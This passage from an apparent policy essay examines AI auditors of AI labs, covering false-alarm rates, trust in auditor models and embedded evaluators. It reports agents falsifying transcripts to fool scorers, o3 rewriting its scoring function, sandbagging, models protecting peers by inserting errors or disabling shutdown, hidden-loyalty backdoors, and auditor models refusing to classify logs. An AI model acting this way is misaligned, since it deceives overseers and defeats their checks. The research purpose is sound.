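The attacking agents had tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts for cheating, so they developed ways to falsify them. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests of the method. An earlier sweep for deception had missed them, and the investigators learned of them only on their third visit.

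Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this problem with an economic model. They find that stronger auditing leads agents that still break the rules to hide it better. Rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agents can't find out beforehand which cases the auditor will check. If agents can erase the evidence, deterrence has to come from other measures, such as giving them credit for stopping or making concealment harder.

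Publishing a hash of a lab's logs does not help here, because a log that was false from the start also gets a valid hash. The software that writes the logs therefore has to be inaccessible to the agents whose actions it records.

### How often AI auditors are right

METR could list the errors it had caught but not say how many it had missed. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson published a study that measured how often AI auditors make mistakes on logs that people had already labelled. Most of the logs came from MALT, a METR collection of logs of leading models working on test tasks. The rest came from a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

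The auditors were GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They looked for two kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to get a better score. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming, for instance by hiding a dangerous skill so that developers won't restrict the model.

At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of logs with no misbehavior, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

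Some of the cheating was easy to spot. For example, every auditor caught OpenAI's o3 model, which had rewritten the function that scored its work so that every submission passed, and had explained this in its chain of thought. The auditors missed some subtler cases.

The sandbagging figure is less certain to apply elsewhere because the examples were artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage a task, then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that underperformed without being told to might leave different traces.

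Hall and Thompson also tried two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to classify the logs. They suspected a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's original wording so they could compare the results. A model that refuses is useless as an auditor in an enclave where nobody can rephrase the request, so the parties should test for refusals before they sign an agreement.

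Reconstructing a whole incident seems to be harder than labelling one log. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes MessageBoardAuditBench, a benchmark in which AI models investigate message-board records and write a report. The score depends mostly on how many important findings the report covers. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of 51.5%, although refusals often caused the system to switch to Opus 4.8 partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR had used, scored 48.6%. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 38.4%, partly because it was worse at deciding which findings to include.

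### When most alarms are false

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but it can produce far more false alarms than real ones if violations are rare. Let p be the share of logs that contain a violation, d the share of violations that the auditor catches and f the share of innocent logs that it flags. The share of its alarms that are false is then

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 logs, 1% of which contain reward hacking. At the rates above, it catches 98 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900 logs. So 83% of the 593 flagged logs contain no reward hacking. The table gives the results for other levels of misconduct.

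| Share of logs with a violation | Real cases flagged | Innocent logs flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 31% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 500 | 99.8% |

OpenTools estimates that human reviewers would face 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 violations correctly flagged. With a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would arise if about 3% or 4% of the logs contained violations.

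One of METR's sweeps looked for agents that had considered warning a human about the attack. It returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The investigators could check ten cases by reading them, but they couldn't have checked 500 that way.

A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If it had the same error rates and reviewed the 593 flagged logs, about 96 real cases and 25 innocent ones would remain, so only about a fifth of the remaining alarms would be false. But the same model would probably repeat many of its mistakes if it were run again. Auditors from two developers would be better, though they may also make some of the same mistakes.

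The problem is worse for a single yes-or-no question about a whole set of records, such as the batches that two states might check under a treaty. An auditor with a 5% false-positive rate for each transcript would almost certainly answer "yes" if asked whether any agent broke the rules in 1,300 innocent transcripts. Even with a 0.1% rate, it would wrongly answer "yes" 73% of the time. A right of appeal would help the lab, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from the answer if nearly every audit ended in a false "yes".

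It would often be better to ask how common the violations are. If the auditor flags a share q of the logs, the parties can estimate the true share as

p = (q − f) / (d − f).

In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of the logs, which gives the correct estimate of 1%. With 10,000 logs, chance makes that estimate uncertain by about half a percentage point either way. The estimate also depends heavily on knowing f. If the real false-positive rate on this lab's logs were 6% rather than 5%, the same 5.93% would be consistent with no violations at all. Hall and Thompson also consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for work that requires catching nearly every case.

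Other kinds of misconduct are much harder to detect than reward hacking. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent up to 90 minutes examining a record of research for signs of deliberate sabotage. At one threshold, they caught 51% of the sabotage but also flagged 31% of the innocent work. A lower threshold raised these figures to 82% and 73%. If 1% of real projects involved sabotage, about 1.6% of the alarms at the first threshold would be correct.

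Training an auditor to find problems can increase false alarms. When Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an auditor for concerning findings, it learned to manufacture them. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by making half of the training cases innocent. The resulting auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on a measure of avoiding false positives, and its audits were slightly better than those of a much larger model. A regulator should therefore ask how many innocent cases an auditor saw in training, as well as how many guilty ones it catches.

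### What the seven questions settled

METR's questions were fixed in advance, but the answers could be as long as necessary, so they only half met the proposal's definition of narrow.

| Question | Answer | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on the research prototype, 5% on Sol | How OpenAI had trained and used the prototype |
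| What were the agents' instructions? | To attack each target only through one specified weakness | Whether training to cooperate led them to follow other agents' requests |
| What happened, and in what order? | A detailed account of 8–13 July | Why many agents stopped at once on 12 July |
| How did the agents reason? | They knew the attack was out of bounds, but wanted to help one another cheat | How fairly Sol chose its examples |
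| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mostly from automated checks and rarely from people | Whether the sweeps missed subtler cases |
| Did they work together? | Yes, in projects of up to hundreds of agents | How much this helped them cheat |
| Did the exercises contribute? | Yes, partly because an estimated 30–40% were impossible to solve as intended | Whether the agents would behave like this elsewhere |

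The last three questions could have gone through a yes-or-no gate, and the answer to each would have been "yes". For the question about concealment, that answer would have been misleading. A reader might have thought the agents were plotting to deceive their developers, whereas METR found that they mostly wanted to fool an automated scorer that didn't exist. Asking separately about automated checks and people would have shown the difference, but the parties would have needed to know in advance that it mattered.

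The timing mattered too. If the investigators had been required to answer yes or no after the second visit on whether the agents had falsified their transcripts, they would probably have said "no". A gate that also allowed "cannot tell" would have been safer, since they knew by then that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

Interviews helped them understand how OpenAI had put the datasets together. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents alone are no more useful than none. That is an exaggeration, since METR learned a lot from the transcripts, but an AI auditor that can only read files couldn't ask an engineer why a set of transcripts looks incomplete.

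The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

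METR and Redwood later audited OpenAI's internal monitoring and found flaws that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reported in October. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the auditors hadn't verified this. Even perfect answers to the investigators' original seven questions would not have revealed these flaws. Part of the remedy is to let investigators return with new questions, and METR has since asked for standing access.

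### An auditor with nothing to forget

The investigation put two parts of the proposal into practice. Outsiders agreed on their questions with the company beforehand, and AI agents read most of the evidence. There was no secure enclave or attestation, so METR had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI's editing took the place of an output gate, and there was no way to make the three investigators forget what they had read.

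The AI agents had less need to forget, because they ran on OpenAI's model and everything they read already belonged to OpenAI. Using this model kept the company's secrets from other developers, but it also meant that OpenAI was being audited by its own model. OpenAI could have influenced the findings through the model's training, without altering any transcripts. There is no evidence that it did, but METR could not rule it out.

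A model might also be lenient towards related models without anyone intending it. In the comments on *How good are slop-vestigators?*, one reader found it odd that the best OpenAI models hadn't suggested that the messages came from an internal deployment, while weaker models had. Another wondered whether GPT-6 Astra had recognised its own style and chosen not to incriminate itself. This is speculation, and poor judgement would explain the result equally well. Testing the same models on records from another developer's agents would help distinguish these explanations.

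A model from another developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had good reason to insist on an enclave and proof of deletion. Enforced forgetting would have made it easier to choose an independent auditor. METR could also have kept Sol and had an open-weight model on an isolated machine read a random hundred of the transcripts. The investigators could then have started their own reading where the two models disagreed.

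## Who checks the auditor model

Most of the developers whose models could have replaced Sol in the Hugging Face investigation compete with OpenAI. Suppose the regulator in the chain-of-thought example has the same problem and asks the lab to admit a rival's auditor model.

The rival may have trained the auditor model to serve its own interests, for instance by answering "yes" whenever the records belong to a competitor. The model may also share the target's flaws, or be lenient towards it, and so overlook what the regulator most wants to find. The lab may mislead even a sound auditor by planting text in the records or giving a persuasive explanation.

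### Searching for a hidden loyalty

The lab could test the rival's model before giving it access, but testing has trouble finding a loyalty that the model acts on only in specific situations. The small test models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* promoted one politician's interests about 70% of the time in the situations the researchers chose as triggers. In similar situations they did so at most once in 40 conversations, and their ordinary replies barely changed. Even when testers knew which politician the models favored, but not what triggered the loyalty, none of the five basic techniques succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

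The rival is the lab's obvious suspect, but the model might instead serve a government, or someone who added material to the training data without the rival's knowledge.

Reading the training data worked better. A language model that rated random samples of the data could pick out the planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of it, though less precisely than when there were more of them. But the training data is one of the rival's trade secrets, so someone would have to examine it without revealing it to the lab, which is the problem the auditor was supposed to solve.

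If there were a way to verify that a model has no hidden aims, the regulator could use it on the target directly. Without one, nobody can verify the auditor. Shumailov and colleagues assume that their trusted model has already passed a check for known backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), and that monitoring tools can stop it if something goes wrong. They do not say who would do the checking.

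The auditor can be much easier to check than the target, so the regress of auditors needing auditors isn't hopeless. A lab may release a larger model every few months, while the auditor can be a smaller one whose weights never change, so the lab, the regulator and outside researchers can spend years examining it. If they pick a model older than their dispute, nobody can have trained it with that dispute in mind. The auditor also has less opportunity to do harm, since it only reads files and gives one answer. But a small, old model is less capable, and people who want to fool it have had longer to learn how.

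The output gate also limits how much a disloyal auditor can leak, but it would still release a false "no". The rival might want the lab to pass, perhaps because it also trains on chains of thought and doesn't want the regulator to take an interest in the practice. A false "yes" will probably come to light when the lab appeals, but nobody will appeal against a false "no".

### Public or secret weights

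If the auditor's weights are public, both sides can search the model for hidden loyalties and repeat the audit later. But the lab can also test its records on its own copy beforehand, changing them until the auditor answers "no". Outsiders may never find out, because a lab that passes doesn't have to show anyone its records. For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues doubted that open models were the best choice, although attestation is much easier with them.

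Secret weights make rehearsal much harder. The rival would probably insist on secrecy anyway, and an enclave can hide the auditor's weights from the lab as well as the lab's records from the rival. A commenter on *Auditor in a Box* argued that such an audit might still work even if the regulator were the only party that trusted the model, because the regulator relies on the answer and the gate limits what the lab can lose through leaks. That seems right about leaks, but the lab would also have to defend itself against any false "yes" from a model it could never examine.

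Rinberg and his colleagues kept the weights public and proposed two defences against prompt injection. In the first, the enclave picks the auditor at random from several models. In the second, each side puts its own injection detector in front of the auditor and keeps it secret from the other side. In an audit, the regulator needs the detector. It would read the lab's records, so it must be unable to change them and must have its own narrow output gate. It would also need to distinguish attacks from harmless examples, since AI labs study prompt injection and may have thousands of such examples in their files.

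The lab can also be required to publish a hash of its records before anyone names the auditor. It then can't tailor the records to that model, though it can still plant text that misleads many models. For the question about reward code, the enclave can also delete the comments and replace the variable names before the auditor reads the code, since neither affects what the reward code receives. This won't work on the logs, because their text is the evidence.

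### Five models from five countries

The same commenter suggested a way to use secret models without trusting any single developer. Five auditor companies from five countries would each supply a model, and the gate would release only the majority's answer. A disloyal model would then need help from at least two others to change the verdict or signal through it.

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the rest. The chance that at least three of the five are compromised is

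10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%.

That is far better than the 10% risk of relying on one model. But it assumes that each model's risk is independent of the others', which would not be true if they shared training data or methods. Suppose half of each model's 10% risk comes from a common source, such as a poisoned dataset that all five companies used. Then there is a 5% chance that all five are compromised together. Each model is still 90% likely to be sound, but the chance of a compromised majority rises to about 5.1%, six times what it would be if the risks were independent.

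The choice of five countries addresses the separate danger that each government might pressure its own company, which could raise the risk for each model well above 10%. The panel could still work if the governments want different things, because three disloyal models are a threat only when they give the same wrong answer. But if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", they could do that without any agreement between them.

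A regulator that fears a false "no" more than a false "yes" can require more than a simple majority before the gate releases a "no". The table assumes that each model independently has the original 10% risk of being compromised, that all compromised models give the same answer, and that the sound ones are always right.

| "No" votes needed for an all-clear | Chance that compromised models can force a false "no" | Chance that they can force a false "yes" |
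|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote and a random choice of auditor also protect differently against prompt injection. If a planted text fools two of the five models, it never succeeds against a majority vote, but it has a 40% chance of success when the enclave picks an auditor at random. If it fools three, it always succeeds against a majority vote, while a random choice still leaves a 40% chance of catching the lab.

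### Models that make the same mistakes

Sound models make mistakes too, and they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. Each item already had labels from 100 people. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

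independent votes. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, five would be worth two, and no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, so a unanimous "no" is less reassuring than it looks.

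Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025 and were reading sentences rather than auditing, so the exact figures may not carry over. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, models that are wrong always agree, since there is only one wrong answer.

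Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on or copy the same models. It also cites evidence that errors become more alike as models become more capable, so the five strongest models may not make the best panel. It recommends directly measuring how correlated the models' errors are, and measuring again whenever a model changes. With frozen auditors, the parties would need to measure this only once for each type of question.

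Measuring how models differ can improve the panel. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen for measured diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but left 5.5 more unanswered, so an audit with such a panel should accept "cannot tell" as an answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to set how many votes a committee should require, based on how often the models fail together and how serious each kind of error is.

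If the regulator avoided the rival by using a model from the lab's own family, it would risk favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families make 9,312 judgments between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, but some judged answers from another model in their family. A judge may prefer its family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family. Each family got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge from that family than from the other judges.

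AI judges seem to favour text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. On average, each token of that text was about twice as predictable to them, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. That may be why hiding the author's name does little to reduce the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The pattern isn't universal. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favoured their own answers, but two marked down other models of the same technical type.

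An auditor tracing what a piece of code receives relies less on taste than a judge of essays does, so a bias of a few points would matter mainly in borderline cases. How the auditor receives the records also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more lenient towards an action when it appeared as their own previous step in a conversation. Telling a model that the action came from the same model did not have this effect by itself. An auditor that reads the logs as outside documents in a new session should therefore avoid this bias.

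Some models have protected another model against their instructions. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them did this in some cases, for example by putting errors into their answers or disabling a shutdown process. Nobody had asked them to protect the other model. They had only learned of past interactions with it, and they protected it more often if it had been cooperative. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, includes inflated scores among the methods. In an audit, an inflated score could be a false "no". A stateless auditor would not remember past interactions with the target, but it might learn of them from the lab's records.

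### Letting the lab explain

A lab can also influence an auditor openly, by answering its suspicions. Krishnan tested this in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), using 150 invented cases. The cases involved purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards, which are documents where developers describe a model's abilities and limits. In each case, an AI system called the actor had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy. An AI auditor read the actor's case and gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the actor then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict.

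Krishnan counted a failure if the auditor was suspicious at first, the actor's reply contained no new evidence, and the auditor still approved, with or without caveats. This happened in 12% of cases. In one case, a model had passed its overall launch threshold but did poorly for small businesses. The auditor noticed that the evidence didn't settle whether the weakness mattered. The actor admitted this, but argued that disclosing the weakness and testing again later would be enough.

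Reminding the auditor to stay independent, and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence, reduced the failures to 4%. When the actor could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. But the sample is small, and even an auditor with a true error rate of 11% would make no errors in 25 cases about one time in twenty. The experiment is good evidence that auditors sometimes back down without new evidence, but it does not precisely measure how much the replies mattered.

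The failures that remained after the reminder were all in the model-card cases, especially those where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could see the auditor's full reasoning. This is a concern for Rowstron's design, which also shows the lab that reasoning, because the lab could aim its appeal at the point where the auditor was unsure.

Krishnan suggests that an auditor who objects to missing evidence should approve only if the evidence arrives or the auditor explains why it is no longer necessary. Krishnan acknowledges that this rule may be too strict, because a better analysis of the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. As another safeguard, a fresh copy of the auditor, with no memory of the earlier exchanges, could read the lab's new evidence without the lab's commentary, and the parties could look more closely if the two copies disagreed.

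Pressure without an argument seems to be less effective. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026), nine current models estimated account balances for a financial auditor. Management had two explanations for a low figure, and documents supported only one. After each model gave its estimate, someone called the estimate too high or too low without offering evidence. The experiment had 6,480 follow-ups, including controls in which the model was only asked to confirm or revise its estimate.

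No model yielded significantly when the client's finance chief asked for a lower figure. When models yielded, it was mostly because a superior or colleague had asked for a more cautious estimate. If the finance chief also hinted at a job for the human auditor, nearly all the models reported it to someone more senior. This is encouraging, but accounting has explicit rules against relying on a client's unsupported word. Wang found that the models differed more where the rules left room for judgement, as they did in Krishnan's cases. An AI auditor may also yield more to pressure from the regulator's side than from the lab's, which could produce a false "yes".

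The records can mislead an auditor even when nobody intends them to. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed the work of groups of agents. It made no false accusations in 7,996 faultless cases where no agent had raised an alarm. But when an agent had wrongly reported a fault, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5. An engineer's mistaken complaint in a lab's files might have a similar effect.

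The wording of the task mattered even more. When the instructions stated that a fault existed, the auditor agreed that there was one in 62% of the faultless cases for one model and 83% for the other. The regulator should therefore ask "Did any reward code receive the chain of thought?" rather than "Which reward code received it?"

### Three hundred planted violations

The regulator can also measure an auditor's reliability by planting violations in sample records. Suppose it plants 300 and the auditor finds them all. An auditor that misses 1% of violations would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing that, so the regulator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted violations with no misses.

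These limits apply only to violations similar to the planted ones. If all 300 planted violations involve code that passes the chain of thought straight to the scorer, the auditor may still miss code that sends it through six other files first. The regulator should also include innocent records, some with mistaken complaints, because an auditor that always answered "yes" would find every planted violation.

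A perfect score on planted violations is also weak evidence of loyalty, since a disloyal auditor can report all of them and then falsely answer "no" in an audit that matters. Suppose a loyal auditor would miss 1% of violations, but there is a 10% chance that the model is disloyal and will answer "no" regardless. The overall chance of a miss is then about 11%, and making the auditor more skilful could reduce it only to 10%.

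To test for loyalty, the regulator could show the auditor the same records under different company names and see whether its verdict changes. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes a similar check, in which the researchers replaced the favoured politician with four others. Their techniques drew out the loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts with the favoured politician's name and 4% to 8% with the others. But the researchers already knew the politician and the trigger.

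The planted records need to look real, in case the auditor behaves differently when it recognises a test. The lab could supply genuine files and let the regulator plant violations in a copy inside the enclave. A stateless auditor won't remember the planted violations, so the regulator can reuse them as long as neither the auditor's maker nor the lab sees them.

If the auditor's weights are public, the lab being audited can plant violations and test whether the auditor finds them. An auditor that misses 1% of violations will miss about ten in a thousand such tests, and a dishonest lab can study those ten before deciding how to cheat.

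## Evaluators inside AI companies: who appoints, pays and limits the auditor

A regulator that has tested an auditor model on planted violations must still decide who picks the model, who writes its questions and who pays for the audit. Labs and outside evaluators began arguing over similar decisions in September 2026, when some of the largest AI companies agreed to let outsiders work in their offices. These embedded evaluators are people with access like an employee's. An AI auditor would join them or take over part of their work. The terms on which labs admit these evaluators show how much a lab will concede when no law compels it.

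### The September pledges

Most outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release, often remotely. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to give evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. An Anthropic researcher resigned the same week with a warning of human extinction. Under the plan, evaluators could publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control and report what access they hadn't received. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the plan within hours, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

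Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, the group Amodei named as an example. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff, which are ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

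On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published evaluators' own conditions in a letter signed by dozens of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked that evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as a company's own assessors. It also asked that they be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and that each lab admit several evaluators with different specialities. The coalition's members would be doing the evaluations, so they had an interest in generous terms, but readers of their reports need most of these terms too.

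Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argued that evaluators have to be inside the company before a model is ready for release. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to testing only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the company is about to release. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place it runs the model. In addition, a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased prototype, so a test of a finished product would have come too late.

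### What the companies have allowed

Anthropic acted first. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices on company equipment, but it kept the right to redact some sensitive findings.

The new terms were a clear improvement on an earlier agreement, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR also had extensive non-public data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July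 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. This shows that METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, though it doesn't resolve Gyges's doubts about METR's authority.

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader can't tell whether another expert would have reached the same conclusion.

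This leaves the reader in much the same position as a regulator who gets a "yes" from a sealed computer. The reader can question METR's staff, who remember what they saw, but Anthropic restricted what they could write because they remember it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. The table draws on Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on the groups' own announcements.

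| Group | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with no published results on unreleased models |
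| Goodfire | The internals of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR will be able to query checkpoints from the run, read records of training and test episodes, see what OpenAI's monitors recorded, and try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, which is related to a proposal METR published on 14 October.

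None of this amounts to an employee's access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own does not. OpenAI decides on every request for more access, although Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not kept that promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a deeper assessment in early 2027.

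Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This limits the main advantage of having evaluators on site. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency".

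### The unlocked door

Unlike an AI auditor with a narrow question, embedded evaluators can follow up when they notice something odd. METR has already found that this ability matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a questionnaire.

The METR employee who ran the exercise described its problems in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance, because every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It could ask whether the architecture of a company's models let them think in something other than English, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of the training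 process, which might have pointed to problems that nobody outside the company had thought of. A friend compared the exercise to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

The best argument against narrow questions is that they cover only what their writers already suspected, and the most serious faults may be ones that nobody suspects. A regulator who had asked only about AuditBench's 14 planted behaviours could have received 14 correct answers without learning of the unplanned fault.

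Redaction also limited who could discuss the evidence. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and the companies could then redact what METR wrote. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When they could finally talk to other experts, many new considerations came up. An earlier embedded exercise was even more isolating. One METR employee worked on it for three weeks and had to avoid revealing anything in meetings with his own manager.

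People use such silos because they can't erase what they have learned. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, the strictest keeping information from most of METR's own staff. An AI auditor needs no silo while it works, since any number of copies can read everything and debate it inside the enclave before the enclave erases them all. But the copies would be debating only the one agreed question, and outside experts still couldn't join in.

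In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic worry, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so auditors have no standard to check compliance against. This is a strong objection to asking "Is this model safe, yes or no?" but a much weaker one to asking "Did any reward code receive the chain of thought?", which has a factual answer whatever researchers eventually conclude about misalignment.

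Apollo Research hopes to narrow the gap by having developers make definite claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators verify or falsify them, and *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that every developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
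3. It never attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. Someone would detect reasoning that led to subversion.

A sealed audit would struggle to give a yes-or-no answer to most of these questions. For the third, an auditor that reads n randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. With 100,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.003%, so a lab that ran a million sessions a day could still have up to about 30 attempts daily. This limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every attempt it reads. The gate could accurately release "fewer than 1 in 33,000", but not "never".

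### Checks that stay when the people leave

METR's questionnaire was weak because its questions were fixed and the companies supplied the answers themselves. An AI auditor would solve only the second problem. All four companies replied that they didn't use the architectures METR had asked about. An AI auditor with access to the model's code and weights could check that reply directly, without a lawyer rewriting its answer, but it couldn't make up for questions METR had failed to ask.

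People can begin with an open-ended inquiry to find the missing questions. Once they know enough to write good narrow questions, a check like the weekly one in Auditor in a Box can keep covering them after the people leave.

Human evaluators would still have to return regularly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks, and its pilot with Apollo Research lasts four months. Automated checks would be most useful between visits, for the few things evaluators already know to look for.

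A sealed auditor could also help with redactions. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to protect its own secrets, and outsiders have to trust that none of it undermined the published conclusions. Anthropic and METR could let an auditor model read the full and redacted versions in an enclave and answer whether the removed evidence supports METR's main conclusion, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer. This answer would be less convincing than the evidence, particularly where experts disagree about how to interpret it, but the public currently has no such check.

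### What each kind of access can support

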